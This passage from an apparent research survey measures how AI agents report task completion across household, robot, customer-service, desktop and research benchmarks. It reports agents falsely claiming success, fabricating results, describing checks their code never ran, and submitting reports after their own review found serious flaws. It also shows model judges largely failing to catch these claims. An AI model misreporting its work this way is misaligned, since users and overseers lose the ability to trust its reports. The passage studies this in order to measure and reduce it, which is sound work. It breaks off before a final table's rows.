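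The signals may have helped agents recognise completion as well as reach it. If an agent clicks on a lamp and gets no warning that it is too far away, the click is more likely to have worked. This may partly explain why Qwen3.6-27B's correct reports increased more than its completed tasks. The experiment is good evidence that easier movement doesn't fix every model's reporting, but it doesn't show how much of the other models' improvement came from better movement alone.

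The broad patterns were stable. Chen and colleagues repeated the original test on 20 open models, some of them outside the main comparison, and $B$ stayed less than a point from its average for all but one. They did not repeat the test on the closed models. They also removed the two warnings against unsupported claims from the instructions, which changed $B$ by at most 4.8 points. Scores on individual kinds of task changed more, but these changes partly cancelled out in the totals. Without the warnings, Qwen3-VL-4B's score on state checking fell from 47.2 to 20.0 per cent, while Qwen3-VL-32B's rose from 51.2 to 71.2. Results for one model on one kind of task are therefore much less reliable than the totals.

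Making the report mandatory may cause some of the failures. Many assistants would turn on a lamp and stop without saying anything, but an agent in this test must also choose an action named "report" and the right label. The results describe how models behave under that rule.

### Robot manipulation with a hidden verifier

CodeActionBench, from Lyu and colleagues, gives agents more information to judge by. The agent controls a simulated two-armed robot by calling tools or writing Python programs. It can take pictures from several cameras, measure the gap between the robot's fingers and check whether they are touching something. It doesn't receive the exact positions of objects. The 25 tasks include stacking bowls, hanging a mug on a rack and lifting a pot without tilting it.

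The instructions tell the agent to call "done" when the task is complete or when it cannot proceed, and this call counts as its claim of completion. A verifier then checks the result, and the agent never learns the verdict. In 21 tasks, the verifier checks the final state, so an agent that stacks three bowls and then knocks them over fails. In the other four, it checks whether an event happened during the attempt, such as the agent pressing a bell.

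Lyu and colleagues tested nine combinations of a model and a harness, the software that sends the model its instructions, runs its tool calls and manages its memory. Each combination made 75 attempts, three at every task. Claude Opus 5 ran both in a reference harness built for the benchmark and in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding software. GPT-6 Astra ran only in OpenAI's Codex CLI.

| Result and claim | GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | Claude Opus 5, reference harness | Claude Opus 5, Claude Code |
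|---|---|---|---|
| **Successful attempts** | **55** | **37** | **34** |
| Claimed success | 54 | 36 | 30 |
| Claimed failure | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No claim | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| **Failed attempts** | **20** | **38** | **41** |
| Admitted failure | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Claimed success | 3 | 13 | 11 |
| No claim | 3 | 11 | 18 |

All three systems usually identified their successes correctly, and they differed mostly after failures. Astra reported 70 per cent of its failures, compared with 37 and 29 per cent for the two Opus systems. Every attempt in this table without a claim ended when it reached a limit on tool calls or simulated time.

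The two Opus columns show why missing claims need their own row. Opus made false claims in 27 per cent of failed attempts in Claude Code and 34 per cent in the reference harness, but it also hit a limit more often in Claude Code, so the lower share may not reflect better judgment. Among failed attempts in which Opus made a claim, the claim was false in 11 of 23 in Claude Code and 13 of 27 in the reference harness, or 48 per cent in both. When Opus claimed success, it was right 73 per cent of the time in either harness. The harness seems to have affected whether Opus made a claim more than whether the claim was true.

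The limits affected the weaker systems far more. Across all nine combinations, 345 of 491 failed attempts ended without a claim of completion. GPT-5.6 Sol reached the limit on tool calls in 52 of its 75 attempts, partly because it issued most of its operations one at a time. A Python program counts as one call however many operations it contains. The four combinations that relied most on programs reached the call limit in 6 per cent of attempts, compared with 57 per cent for the other five.

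An agent that makes one call at a time has few or no calls left to check its work. To confirm that the tasks were possible, Lyu and colleagues wrote their own solutions, knowing where everything was. Their solution for lifting the pot took 42 operations, and the limit for that task is 42 calls. An agent that has to find the pot first, and makes one call at a time, will probably run out before it can inspect the result, so researchers learn very little about its judgment if it never reports that it has finished.

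Writing programs doesn't guarantee accurate claims either. Gemini 3.6 Flash put 87 per cent of its calls into programs and made 37 explicit claims, 19 of which were false claims of success.

The samples are small for comparing how honestly the systems report failure. If attempts are treated as independent, Astra's three false claims in 20 failures are compatible with a true rate of about 5 to 36 per cent, and Opus's 13 in 38 with a rate of about 21 to 50 per cent. The attempts are not fully independent, because all three attempts at a task start from the same scene, and Astra's 20 failures come from only ten tasks. The systems also failed on different tasks, and some failures are easier to see than others. A mug on the floor is obvious, but a can standing slightly too far from a pot may look correct.

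### Requiring evidence before an agent may stop

The tests above let the agent decide when to stop, and they check its decision afterwards. *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) presents a rule, evidence-carrying termination, under which the agent can only propose that it has finished. A separate program accepts the proposal if the agent supplies evidence for every requirement, and otherwise tells the agent to continue.

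Suppose the task is to find how many more units a shop in Leeds sold in May than a shop in York. Before the run, someone other than the agent writes a list of requirements. The answer must be one number, calculated by subtraction from both shops' May records. During the run, the system keeps a receipt for each tool call that lists the result, the shop and the month.

When the agent wants to finish, it submits the number, the receipts it relies on and the calculation. The program checks that the receipts exist, that the calls succeeded, and that they cover the right shops and month. It then repeats the calculation. If Leeds sold 540 units and York 500, a claim of 50 fails because the result is 40. A claim of 40 based on York's April record also fails. Each refusal comes with a reason, which the agent can use to fix the problem. With $R$ for the requirements, $E$ for the receipts and $C$ for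 the agent's proposal, the decision is

$$V(C, E, R) = \begin{cases} \text{complete} & \text{if every required claim passes every check} \\ \text{continue} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Liu first tried the rule on fixed records of 36 tasks, each with eight kinds of planted fault, such as a missing answer or an altered value. It approved none of the 288 faulty records. The stopping rules of an existing agent system approved 252. A language model that read the full record approved 56, but it also did not approve 18 of the 36 records that had no fault. Liu chose the faults to match the rule's checks, so its perfect result is unsurprising.

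A second experiment let the agents keep working after a refusal. Its main analysis covered 22 new tasks, with three runs from each of two starting points. The agent started either with all the evidence it needed or with some of it missing but still obtainable. Each agent could make up to four decisions and three further tool calls.

| What decides whether the agent may stop | Stopped too early (of 66) | Continued needlessly (of 66) | Completed with support (of 132) | Average turns |
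|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing stopping rules | 47 | 0 | 84 | 1.02 |
| The same rules with one attempt at recovery | 40 | 0 | 92 | 1.09 |
| Language model reading the full record | 18 | 21 | 64 | 2.34 |
| Evidence-carrying termination | 0 | 0 | 97 | 1.99 |

The rule eliminated premature stops without causing any needless continuation. The language model, by contrast, had kept the agent from stopping in 21 of the 66 runs where the evidence was already complete. The existing system with recovery, Liu's main comparison, also caused no needless continuation, but it stopped too early in 40 of the 66 runs with missing evidence.

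Preventing those 40 stops produced only five more completed tasks, 97 against 92. The other 35 runs under Liu's rule ended without a supported answer. For the user, most of the benefit was that the system no longer presented unfinished work as finished. The interval for the difference in completed tasks runs from 0 to 9.1 percentage points, so the experiment rules out a large reduction in completion but does not establish an increase.

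The rule used 0.9 more turns, about 4,650 more tokens and 2.3 more seconds per run than the existing system with recovery, and cost about a quarter of a cent more. Much of the extra work was useful, since half of the runs began with evidence missing.

The result depends on the list of requirements and the receipts. If the list leaves out a requirement, the program will approve an answer that ignores it. If a tool returns a false sales figure, the program will repeat the calculation with that figure. The rule suits questions whose answers a program can recompute, and Liu tested only those. In the lamp task, a receipt for the click would prove only that the agent had clicked. Proving that the lamp is lit would require a sensor that the agent cannot influence. *Bounded Loops* proposes a similar check for software agents and notes that someone must still measure how often the checker approves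 bad work.

Liu's experiment measures the whole system, not the model's own judgment of when it is finished. An agent that proposes to stop at every turn could do well under the rule, because the program gives a reason for each refusal and eventually accepts a supported answer.

### What simulation and small samples leave open

All three designs require access to the true state of the task. In a simulator, a program can read whether a lamp is on or where a bowl is to the millimetre. In a real home, a person would have to check a robot's claims or install sensors for each kind of job, so false claims would be harder to count. Agents might also make false claims at a different rate than in simulation, since real rooms have worse light, more clutter and objects that the designers never listed.

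Simulated time also makes a slow agent look better than it is. GPT-6 Astra's median attempt in CodeActionBench took 477 seconds, but only about 33 seconds passed in the simulated world, because the limit on physical time excludes the time the model spends thinking. *Mind2Act World* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), another test of robot manipulation, also used a simulator that pauses while the agent decides what to do. In a real kitchen, a pot can boil over after the agent takes its last picture, so a claim that was accurate then could be false by the time anyone reads it.

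These tests are limited more by the variety of their tasks than by the number of runs. VIGIL has 1,000 episodes, but they all use one simulator. On its longer tasks, which required finding an object and operating it, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the goal 26 per cent of the time and most models less than 10 per cent. That leaves too few completed episodes to show how well agents recognise the end of a long task, which is where users would most want to rely on their reports. CodeActionBench has one robot and one fixed scene per task, so moving an object could change its results. Liu used invented data and a single model set-up. Repeating the same tasks would make these measurements more precise, but only new homes, robots and kinds of work would show whether the agents stop and report in the same way elsewhere.

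## What records of agent runs show about false claims and missed stops

Researchers can study work outside simulated homes and robotics by sorting through records of agent runs. The records discussed here cover refunds, spreadsheets and research reports. Most of these agents never had to state in a fixed format whether they had succeeded, so researchers must infer it from the closing message, the last few actions or the files left behind.

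### False claims in customer-service runs

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* draws on 9,876 runs from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark. In these runs, eight models handle requests to an airline, a shop or a telecom company, and a program plays the customer. A run succeeds if the environment ends in the required state, whatever the agent says. Of the 1,730 failed runs, the author counts 616 as false completion claims.

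The labels come from word patterns in the agent's last message. One set of patterns matches claims of completion, such as "successfully", "has been" or "you're all set". Another matches admissions, such as "I cannot", a transfer to a human, or "shall I proceed". A failed run counts as a false claim if its last message matches only the first set, as an honest failure if it matches only the second, and as ambiguous if it matches both or neither.

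These patterns are crude. A message saying that a case "has been" escalated would count as a claim of completion. An agent that ends by asking permission to go ahead counts as honestly reporting failure, although it may not have finished the conversation. If an agent cancelled one booking as asked, forgot to change another, and truthfully wrote that the first had been cancelled, its run would fail and its message would count as a false claim.

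To check the labels, people read the full records of 200 failed runs. They agreed with the label for 92 of the 100 runs marked as false claims and 91 of the 100 marked as honest failures. So the patterns are more accurate than they look, at least for the runs they could classify. The check left out the 361 ambiguous runs, about a fifth of all failures.

| Kind of business | Runs | Failed runs | False claims, share of failures | Honest failures | Ambiguous | False claims, share of all runs |
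|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% | 0.4% |

A customer who is told that a request is complete doesn't know whether the run succeeded, so the share of completion claims that are false matters more to that customer than the share of failures that end in a claim. The labels show that at least 7 per cent of claims were false. There were 616 false claims, and if all 8,146 successful runs also ended with a claim, the total would be 8,762. If some successful runs ended without one, the false share would be higher.

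The rate for individual models ranged from 13 per cent of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79 per cent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The two Claude models had rates of about 30 to 35 per cent, and the Gemini models and GLM-5 about 40 to 50. Labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain differences this large. But the models failed on different tasks, and a model that often ends by asking whether to proceed would have a low rate even if it were no better at recognising failure.

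The author looked at Qwen3-Max-Thinking's reasoning and found that the model tended to argue that an action should have worked, instead of checking whether it had, and then told the customer it was done. In runs with false claims, its reasoning averaged 1,274 characters, compared with 486 for other models. A more useful comparison would be with the same model's successful runs, because its reasoning may be just as long and confident when it is right. The other Qwen model also had a high rate of false claims, so the cause could be something the two models share, such as their training, rather than the extra thinking. Still, the result fits VIGIL's finding that thinking made Qwen3-VL-32B claim success more often, whether or not it had succeeded.

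### Why telecom had so few false claims

Only the agent can change the environment in the airline and retail tasks, but in telecom the simulated customer can also act and check the result. If the agent claims to have restored a phone's connection, the customer may reply that the phone still doesn't work, which would give the agent a chance to try again or admit failure.

This is a plausible reason for the 3 per cent rate, but the author presents it only as a hypothesis. The data include only one business of this kind, telecom, with 15 false claims, and telecom differs from the other two businesses in ways besides who can check the result.

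The word patterns could also have lowered the telecom figure, because many of them concern bookings, orders, refunds and cancellations. A false statement that "your connection should work now" would match none of them, so the run would count as ambiguous. But this can't explain the whole difference, because even if every ambiguous telecom run contained a false claim, the rate would rise only to 21 per cent, less than half the rate for airlines.

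A direct test would keep the tasks fixed and vary only whether the customer can check the result. If false claims fell when the customer could check, researchers could look at whether the agent had corrected the work or only become more careful about what it said.

### Why model judges missed the false claims

Companies often use a second language model to judge whether an agent has completed its task. The same study tested five such judges on 295 runs. For each run, each judge gave a verdict and a confidence level. The table shows how well the judges separated false claims from real successes, measured by AUROC, another name for the AUC used earlier for probes. A score of 0.5 is chance.

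| Judge | Whole run | Without the closing message | Without any of the agent's messages | With the task's official requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 | 0.632 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 | 0.529 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.528 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 | not tested |

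No judge scored above 0.64. Asking the judges to work through a checklist or go turn by turn did not help. The author attributes this to confident closing messages misleading the judges. Three of the judges, rating the likelihood of failure from 0 to 1, gave runs with confident wording scores 0.27 to 0.36 lower than runs that admitted failure.

Confident wording can't fully explain the judges' poor scores, though, because the scores stayed close to chance when the agent's messages were removed. In another test, GPT-4o rewrote honest closing messages to claim success, and two judges each changed their verdict in only 11 of 45 cases. The judges seem to have had trouble telling from the tool calls whether the task was complete, even with a list of the expected actions.

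Part of that trouble may come from how the study prepared the records. For the study's own classifiers, the author cut the inputs of each tool call to 200 characters and the results to 300. If the judges read the same shortened text, they lacked some of the evidence they needed. The judges are also older models, so newer ones may do better.

Simple classifiers based on word frequencies did much better, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks they had not seen in training. When each method could flag 10 per cent of runs for a person to check, a classifier found 72 per cent of the false claims and the best judge found 13 per cent. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms. Unlike the judges, it also had the advantage of being trained on labelled runs from the same benchmark. Classifiers trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, scored no better than about 0.7, so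 a company would need labelled examples from its own business.

### An older set of coding runs

The study also includes runs from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to use apps for email, payments, music and shopping. The models are GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder, so the results are mainly of historical interest. But the agents recorded "success" or "fail" in a database, so there is no need to interpret a message.

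Agents claimed success in 1,425 of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, or 75.8 per cent. This figure leaves out a large part of the data. Two of the four agent designs never recorded "fail", so the author treated their status as uninformative and excluded them, along with runs that had no status.

The second exclusion matters a good deal because 1,042 runs in the two remaining designs stopped without recording a status. The agents in those runs neither finished nor made a false claim. If all of these runs count as failures, the share of failures with a false claim falls from 76 to 49 per cent. CodeActionBench had the same problem with runs that hit a limit before the agent made any claim.

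False claims made up 88 per cent of the failures on the easiest tasks and 70 per cent on the hardest. The author suggests that agents claim success on easy tasks after very little work, since those that falsely claimed success made 23 calls on average, compared with 37 for those that admitted failure. Alternatively, the agents may have noticed and fixed the obvious errors on easy tasks, leaving mostly hidden ones.

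The judges scored at most 0.54 on AppWorld, but this score is weak evidence of whether they can detect false claims. The test compared false claims with honest failures and included no successful runs. A perfect judge would mark every task as unfinished and have no reason to rate the two groups differently, so it would score about 0.5.

### Separating missed stops, premature stops and loops

To study agents that stop too early or too late, researchers first have to classify the failures in their runs. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists ten types of failure, three of which concern how a run continues or ends. These are "termination miss", which is a missed stop, "premature termination", and "step loop", in which an agent repeats earlier steps for no good reason.

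The three types need different remedies. An agent that continues after finishing needs to detect that the task is done, or to stop when it does detect this, while an agent stuck in a loop may already correctly classify the task as unfinished.

Many failed runs also fit several types. If an agent reads the wrong row of a table, skips a check that would have caught the mistake, and submits its answer, one researcher might blame the misreading and another the early submission. Bi and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared their results with an existing dataset. That dataset usually marks the first mistake, while their method picks the mistake that best explains the final failure, often a later step such as a check, a submission or the end of the run. Two studies can therefore report different rates of premature stopping from the same records.

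Language models cannot yet dependably identify the type of failure in a run. Bi and colleagues planted a known failure in each of 303 runs. Given a whole run and the list of ten types, GPT-4o named the right type in about 20 per cent of cases and GPT-5.1 in about 19 per cent. A method that first turned the run into a structured graph and then tested for each type separately raised this to between 42 and 46 per cent, though the scoring was lenient, because a result counted as correct if any of the types the method named was the right one.

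The researchers started with successful runs and spread the planted failures roughly evenly over the ten types, so the 303 runs can't show how common each type is in practice.

### Missed stops in everyday desktop software

*Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,258 commands from eight blind people who used an agent on their own computers for three weeks. The commands covered 12 Windows programs, including Word, Excel and PowerPoint. GPT-5 carried out the commands at the time, and the researchers later ran them again with four other models, each time in a freshly opened program.

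The agent looks at a screenshot and a list of the controls on the screen, takes one action, and looks again. It ends the run by writing "done", and the software then tells the user aloud that the task is complete. A sighted person could check this by glancing at the screen, but a blind user has to explore the document with a screen reader, so a wrong or missing "done" takes more effort to discover.

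GPT-5 completed 52.5 per cent of the commands, and the other models between 37.9 and 48.5 per cent. Across all five models, 2,148 attempts were partial completions, in which the agent did at least one necessary step but did not finish the task. The researchers found a termination failure in 410 of these, which is 19.1 per cent of partial completions and 6.5 per cent of all attempts.

In one of them, a user's command required a new sheet in Excel. The agent created the sheet but never wrote "done". It kept activating the same control and adding unwanted sheets, so the missed stop spoiled a result that had been correct.

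Kodandaram and colleagues count three behaviours as termination failures: stopping too early, going on without changing anything, and repeating an action when it no longer helps. They don't give separate figures, so missed stops could make up anywhere from a handful to most of the 410 cases.

The researchers also left out some missed stops because they looked for this failure only in partial completions. If an agent finished a task, took a few harmless extra steps and then wrote "done", the attempt would probably count as a success. Loops in which the agent made no progress counted as complete failures, so the 410 don't include those either.

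In two other examples, agents stopped before finishing their tasks. One, asked to save a Word file as a PDF, opened the export menu and chose PDF but never pressed the final Save button. Another, asked to set custom margins, couldn't find the setting and told the user that Word had no such option, though it does. The second agent gave up openly, but its reason was false, and a user who believed it might never try again. The researchers discuss both cases under other headings, which again shows how much a count of termination failures depends on the categories used.

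GPT-5 had a termination failure in 17.6 per cent of its partial completions, compared with 19.5 per cent for the other four models combined. The difference is small, and these models are no longer the most capable.

The commands are closer to real use than most benchmarks, but they are not a representative sample of it. The researchers encouraged participants to give at least ten commands a day. Participants avoided tasks that involved banking, passwords or personal documents, and some gave up on kinds of task that had failed repeatedly. The records therefore omit some tasks where a false or missing report would matter most, and some where the agent had already proved unreliable.

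### Research agents that stop early

Longer work gives an agent more opportunities to stop too soon. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 research tasks based on published papers in seven scientific fields. Without human help, the agents had to plan a study, search the literature, run the analysis, write a report and review it. Eight combinations of a model and its surrounding software each attempted every task once, for 800 runs in total. Another agent then examined each run's logs, code, data and report, and sorted the problems it found into 45 types.

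Premature termination here means giving up as soon as something goes wrong, or "at the first sign of execution friction". The audits identified it in 129 of the 800 runs (16.1 per cent), and reported it with reservations in another 108.

The main example doesn't fit that definition well. Qwen3.7-Max stopped after about 65 seconds with only a hypothesis, although nothing had gone wrong. The model wrote that it had completed the first stage and was ready for its next instruction, but no further instruction was coming. Its statement was accurate, so this was a premature stop without a false completion claim. The model seems to have misunderstood how the run worked, and its behaviour might have been reasonable in an ordinary chat.

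Something similar happened in two runs that the audits labeled differently. In one, Qwen3.7-Max started a long calculation in the background, promised to check the results, and asked what to do next. Its turn then ended, and the software shut down the calculation. In the other, Claude Sonnet 5 left a model training and relied on a tool to wake it up later. The system closed before that happened, and the agent delivered no predictions. A run can have several labels, so these two may be among the 129. They suggest that some agents end their turn expecting another one, which is different from believing that the work is complete.

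All runs had fixed limits on time and tokens. Fei and colleagues acknowledge that these limits may have caused some of the early stops, but they don't report how much time or how many tokens each agent had left. This matters because quitting with most of the time unused is a different problem from rushing to submit something in the last minutes.

### Reports that claim more than the agent did

A research agent can also deliver a report that looks complete when it has done only part of the work. The table shows how often the audits found such problems.

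| Problem | Runs, of 800 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agent found a serious flaw in its own review and left it uncorrected | 660 | 82.5% |
| Code differed from the method the agent described | 577 | 72.1% |
| Report made claims with no trace in the code or logs | 484 | 60.5% |
| Agent made up results | 125 | 15.6% |

The rate of made-up results varied most between systems. The audits found them in 3 of 100 runs each for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, and in 36 of 100 for Qwen3.7-Max. A made-up result is a false claim about work done, even if the agent never wrote that the task was complete. In a different kind of fabrication, DeepSeek-V4-Pro described a cross-check based on 30 passages from one historical text and 14 from another, but its code contained no such check.

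The most common problem is closely related to stopping. One agent compared a simple method for forecasting a building's energy use with a neural network and found the simple method 22.4 per cent more accurate. The network had barely learned anything, so beating it meant very little. The agent noticed this and called the main finding "uninterpretable" in its own review, but still submitted the report with the 22.4 per cent figure at the start of the abstract.

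This agent recognised that its work was unsound and stopped anyway, so better recognition would not have helped. Fei and colleagues point out that nothing in the set-up required an agent to revise its report after the review, so it could treat the review as one more section to write. They suggest that the software could reject a report until the agent had fixed the flaw or withdrawn the claim, but they have not tested this. Their suggestion closely resembles Liu's rule, which lets an agent only propose that it has finished.

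The 82.5 per cent figure is probably too high because of how the audits worked. The instructions normally required each audit to list at least 28 problems, including at least three from the review stage and ten from the stage in which the agent ran its experiments. If an audit fell short of the standard, the next attempt had to list at least five more problems than the last. An auditor therefore had to keep looking until it found enough problems, even in a good run. It could leave a problem unlabelled if none of the 45 types fitted, but the rules still favoured high counts.

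Human experts checked 50 of the runs. The auditing agent found about 81 per cent of the problems the experts identified, and about 85 per cent of its labels matched theirs. But the experts used the same rubric, so their agreement with the agent doesn't show whether the rubric overstates the problems. Fei and colleagues also don't report accuracy separately for each type of problem, and they are less confident about the group that includes premature termination and uncorrected flaws.

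The check helps explain why the judges did so badly on customer-service runs. Fei and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5 label the 50 research runs in a single pass from the transcript alone, and it found only 64 per cent of the problems the experts had identified. The auditing agent, which could open the files and run code, found 17 percentage points more. Someone who reads only what an agent wrote will miss claims that the agent's files contradict.

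## Whether more capable models judge completion better

A model may make fewer false completion claims because it judges its own work better, or only because it fails less often. To distinguish the two causes, let $H$ be the share of finished tasks on which the model claims success, and $F$ the share of unfinished tasks on which it does. Better judgment raises $H$, lowers $F$, or both, so $H - F$ should grow. This difference is 0 for a model that claims success on every task or on none, and 1 for a model that claims success on all finished tasks and no unfinished ones.

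### Two rates on the robot tasks

The counts that Lyu and colleagues give for their robot-manipulation test are enough to calculate both rates for three systems.

| | GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | Claude Opus 5, reference harness | Claude Opus 5, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success claims on finished tasks ($H$) | 54 of 55 (98%) | 36 of 37 (97%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Success claims on unfinished tasks ($F$) | 3 of 20 (15%) | 13 of 38 (34%) | 11 of 41 (27%) |
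| Difference ($H - F$) | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

Astra completed the most tasks and has the largest difference. But its lead of 0.20 over Opus in the reference harness is calculated from 58 failures. If the attempts are treated as independent, the 95 per cent interval for that lead is about −0.03 to +0.43.

Some attempts ended without a claim, and the models might have judged these correctly or incorrectly. The assumption least favourable to Astra is that it would have falsely claimed success in all three of its failures that ended this way, while Opus would have judged all of its own such attempts correctly. Even then, Astra's difference would be slightly larger than Opus's, at 0.68 compared with 0.66.

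The harness is harder to rule out, because Astra ran only in Codex CLI. Opus scored almost the same in two harnesses, which suggests the harness matters less than the model. Codex CLI could still suit Astra better than either harness suited Opus.

The difference also depends on how readily an agent claims success. Suppose an agent gathers evidence that its work is done and claims success once the evidence passes some threshold. With a strict threshold, it might claim success on 50 per cent of finished tasks and 16 per cent of unfinished ones. With a lax threshold and the same evidence, those figures might be 98 and 84 per cent. The difference falls from 34 points to 14, although the agent distinguishes finished from unfinished work equally well in both cases.

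Psychologists who study perception allow for this with a measure called $d'$ ("d-prime"):

$$d' = z(H) - z(F).$$

Here $z$ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Both versions of the agent above have a $d'$ of about 1, and an agent that can't tell finished from unfinished work has a $d'$ of 0. Astra's $d'$ is about 3.1 and Opus's is about 2.3 in the reference harness. Both numbers are rough because each system had only one success that it didn't claim.

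### The choice of denominator

Astra's three false claims are 15 per cent of its failures, 4 per cent of its attempts and 5 per cent of its claims of success. Opus's false claims in the reference harness are 34 per cent of its failures, 17 per cent of its attempts and 27 per cent of its claims of success. The share of failures describes the model's judgment, but the share of success claims matters more to a user.

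That second share improves whenever a model succeeds more often, even if its judgment stays the same. If Opus kept its two rates but finished 55 of its 75 tasks, as Astra did, it would make about 54 true claims and 7 false ones, and its false share would fall from 27 to 11 per cent. About three-quarters of the gap between the two systems on this measure therefore comes from Astra finishing more tasks, and the rest from its more accurate claims.

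A low rate of false claims among failures can also be misleading. Claude Sonnet 5 has the lowest rate of the nine systems, with one false claim in 73 failures, but it made only five claims in 75 attempts, and one of those five was false.

The mix of failures also changes as models improve, and this alone can change the share of failures that a model reports as successes. Suppose an agent falsely claims success on 10 per cent of its obvious failures, such as a mug on the floor, and on 60 per cent of its subtle ones, such as a mug that hangs slightly off its hook. An older model with 50 obvious and 10 subtle failures makes 5 + 6 = 11 false claims, or 18 per cent of its failures. A newer model with 10 obvious and 10 subtle failures makes 1 + 6 = 7, or 35 per cent. The rate nearly doubles even though the newer model judges each kind of failure as well as the older one. If the newer model had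 eliminated the subtle failures instead, the rate would have fallen to 10 per cent.

The robot tasks show something like the first pattern. Lyu and colleagues assigned each failure to the earliest stage at which something went wrong. Six of the nine systems each had 34 to 51 failures before there was any confirmation that the arm had reached the right place. Astra had only 8 such failures, and the two Opus systems had 13 and 17. The better systems more often failed later, while holding an object or putting it in position, where a mistake is probably harder to see.

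However, this doesn't explain why Astra made fewer false claims than Opus, because their mix of failures was about the same, at least in these broad categories. Failures at those later stages made up 60 per cent of Astra's total, and 61 and 54 per cent of Opus's in its two harnesses.

### Ten models on the same household tasks

VIGIL, the household test from Chen and colleagues, includes far more failures. In the table below, $H$ is the share of completed episodes that the agent correctly reported, including correct labels such as "open" in the state-checking tasks. $F$ is the number of false claims of success divided by the number of uncompleted episodes.

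| Model | Goal reached | $H$ | $F$ | $H - F$ | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 98% | 53% | 0.45 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.7% | 81% | 31% | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 42.0% | 86% | 38% | 0.48 | 1.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 92% | 59% | 0.33 | 1.2 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 44% | 8% | 0.35 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.2% | 48% | 25% | 0.23 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, thinking | 30.7% | 86% | 38% | 0.48 | 1.4 |
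| MiMo-Embodied-7B | 29.5% | 72% | 28% | 0.44 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 85% | 43% | 0.42 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 84% | 87% | −0.03 | −0.1 |

The best and worst models at completing tasks are also the best and worst at judging completion, as measured by $d'$. The models in between show little pattern. Seven of the ten models have a $d'$ between 1.2 and 1.4, although they completed from 29 to 47 per cent of their episodes. The rank correlation between completion and $d'$ is 0.66 for all ten models and 0.53 without Claude Sonnet 4. With so few models, these correlations are weak evidence of a link.

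InternVL3.5-38B and Doubao-Seed-1.8 have very different rates but the same $d'$. InternVL rarely claims success and Doubao often does, so most of the difference between them could come from their thresholds for claiming it.

Thinking made Qwen3-VL-32B claim success more often on both finished and unfinished tasks, but the increase was much greater on finished ones, and $d'$ more than doubled, so thinking did more than shift the model's threshold for claiming success. The model became better at judging when a task was finished even though it became worse at the tasks themselves.

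The nearest thing to a comparison of generations is between Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B, which have the same number of parameters and both ran with thinking. The newer model completed more tasks but correctly reported a smaller share of them, 81 per cent instead of 86, leaving 72 completed episodes unreported instead of 45. It also made fewer false claims, 165 instead of 219. A model that claims success less readily would show both changes. $d'$ stayed at 1.4, so the newer model was not measurably better at judging whether it had finished.

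### Comparisons by size

Chen and colleagues also ran several sizes of the same open models. The table gives averages over two runs, so a few figures differ slightly from those above. False reports include wrong state labels as well as false claims of success.

| Model | Goal reached | Completed episodes correctly reported | False reports, share of all episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 30.9% | 83% | 51% |
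| Qwen3-VL-8B | 26.9% | 94% | 63% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.0% | 50% | 26% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, thinking | 24.1% | 73% | 57% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, thinking | 22.0% | 85% | 52% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, thinking | 28.8% | 83% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 17.2% | 38% | 2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.4% | 70% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 42.6% | 86% | 26% |

Larger Qwen3.5 models generally make more correct reports of completion but also more false ones, so much of their apparent improvement comes from reporting more often. More than half of the smallest model's episodes ended because it wrote too many malformed actions, which is little evidence of how well it judges completion. The trend also doesn't continue to the 397-billion-parameter model, which correctly reported 79 per cent of its completed episodes, less than the 27-billion one.

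The thinking versions of Qwen3-VL give the best evidence that size helps. From 4 to 32 billion parameters, the share of completed episodes they correctly reported as complete rose by 10 percentage points, and false reports of completion fell by 15 points. Among the versions without thinking, the largest model reported completion less often than the two smaller ones, whether or not it had finished.

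VIGIL's state-checking tasks avoid part of the denominator problem, because every model starts in front of the same objects and only has to say what state they are in. When the object was in view at the end, Qwen3-VL-8B gave the right label 93 per cent of the time and the 235-billion-parameter thinking version 77 per cent. For Qwen3.5, the 27-billion-parameter model scored 91 per cent and the 397-billion-parameter model 82 per cent. These results give no sign that larger models are better at this, but the scores vary considerably with the wording of the instructions, so they don't prove that larger models are worse.

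In experiments on reasoning chains by Guan and colleagues and by Aggarwal and colleagues, larger models similarly gave better answers but were no less wasteful with tokens.

### Confidence during long research tasks

A judgment of completion can also be a matter of degree. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models answer difficult research questions by searching the web and reading pages. Each model attempted each question eight times and rated its confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. The researchers used the AUC to measure how well these ratings separated runs that ended with a right answer from runs that didn't.

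| Model | Parameters | Questions answered correctly | AUC halfway | AUC at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
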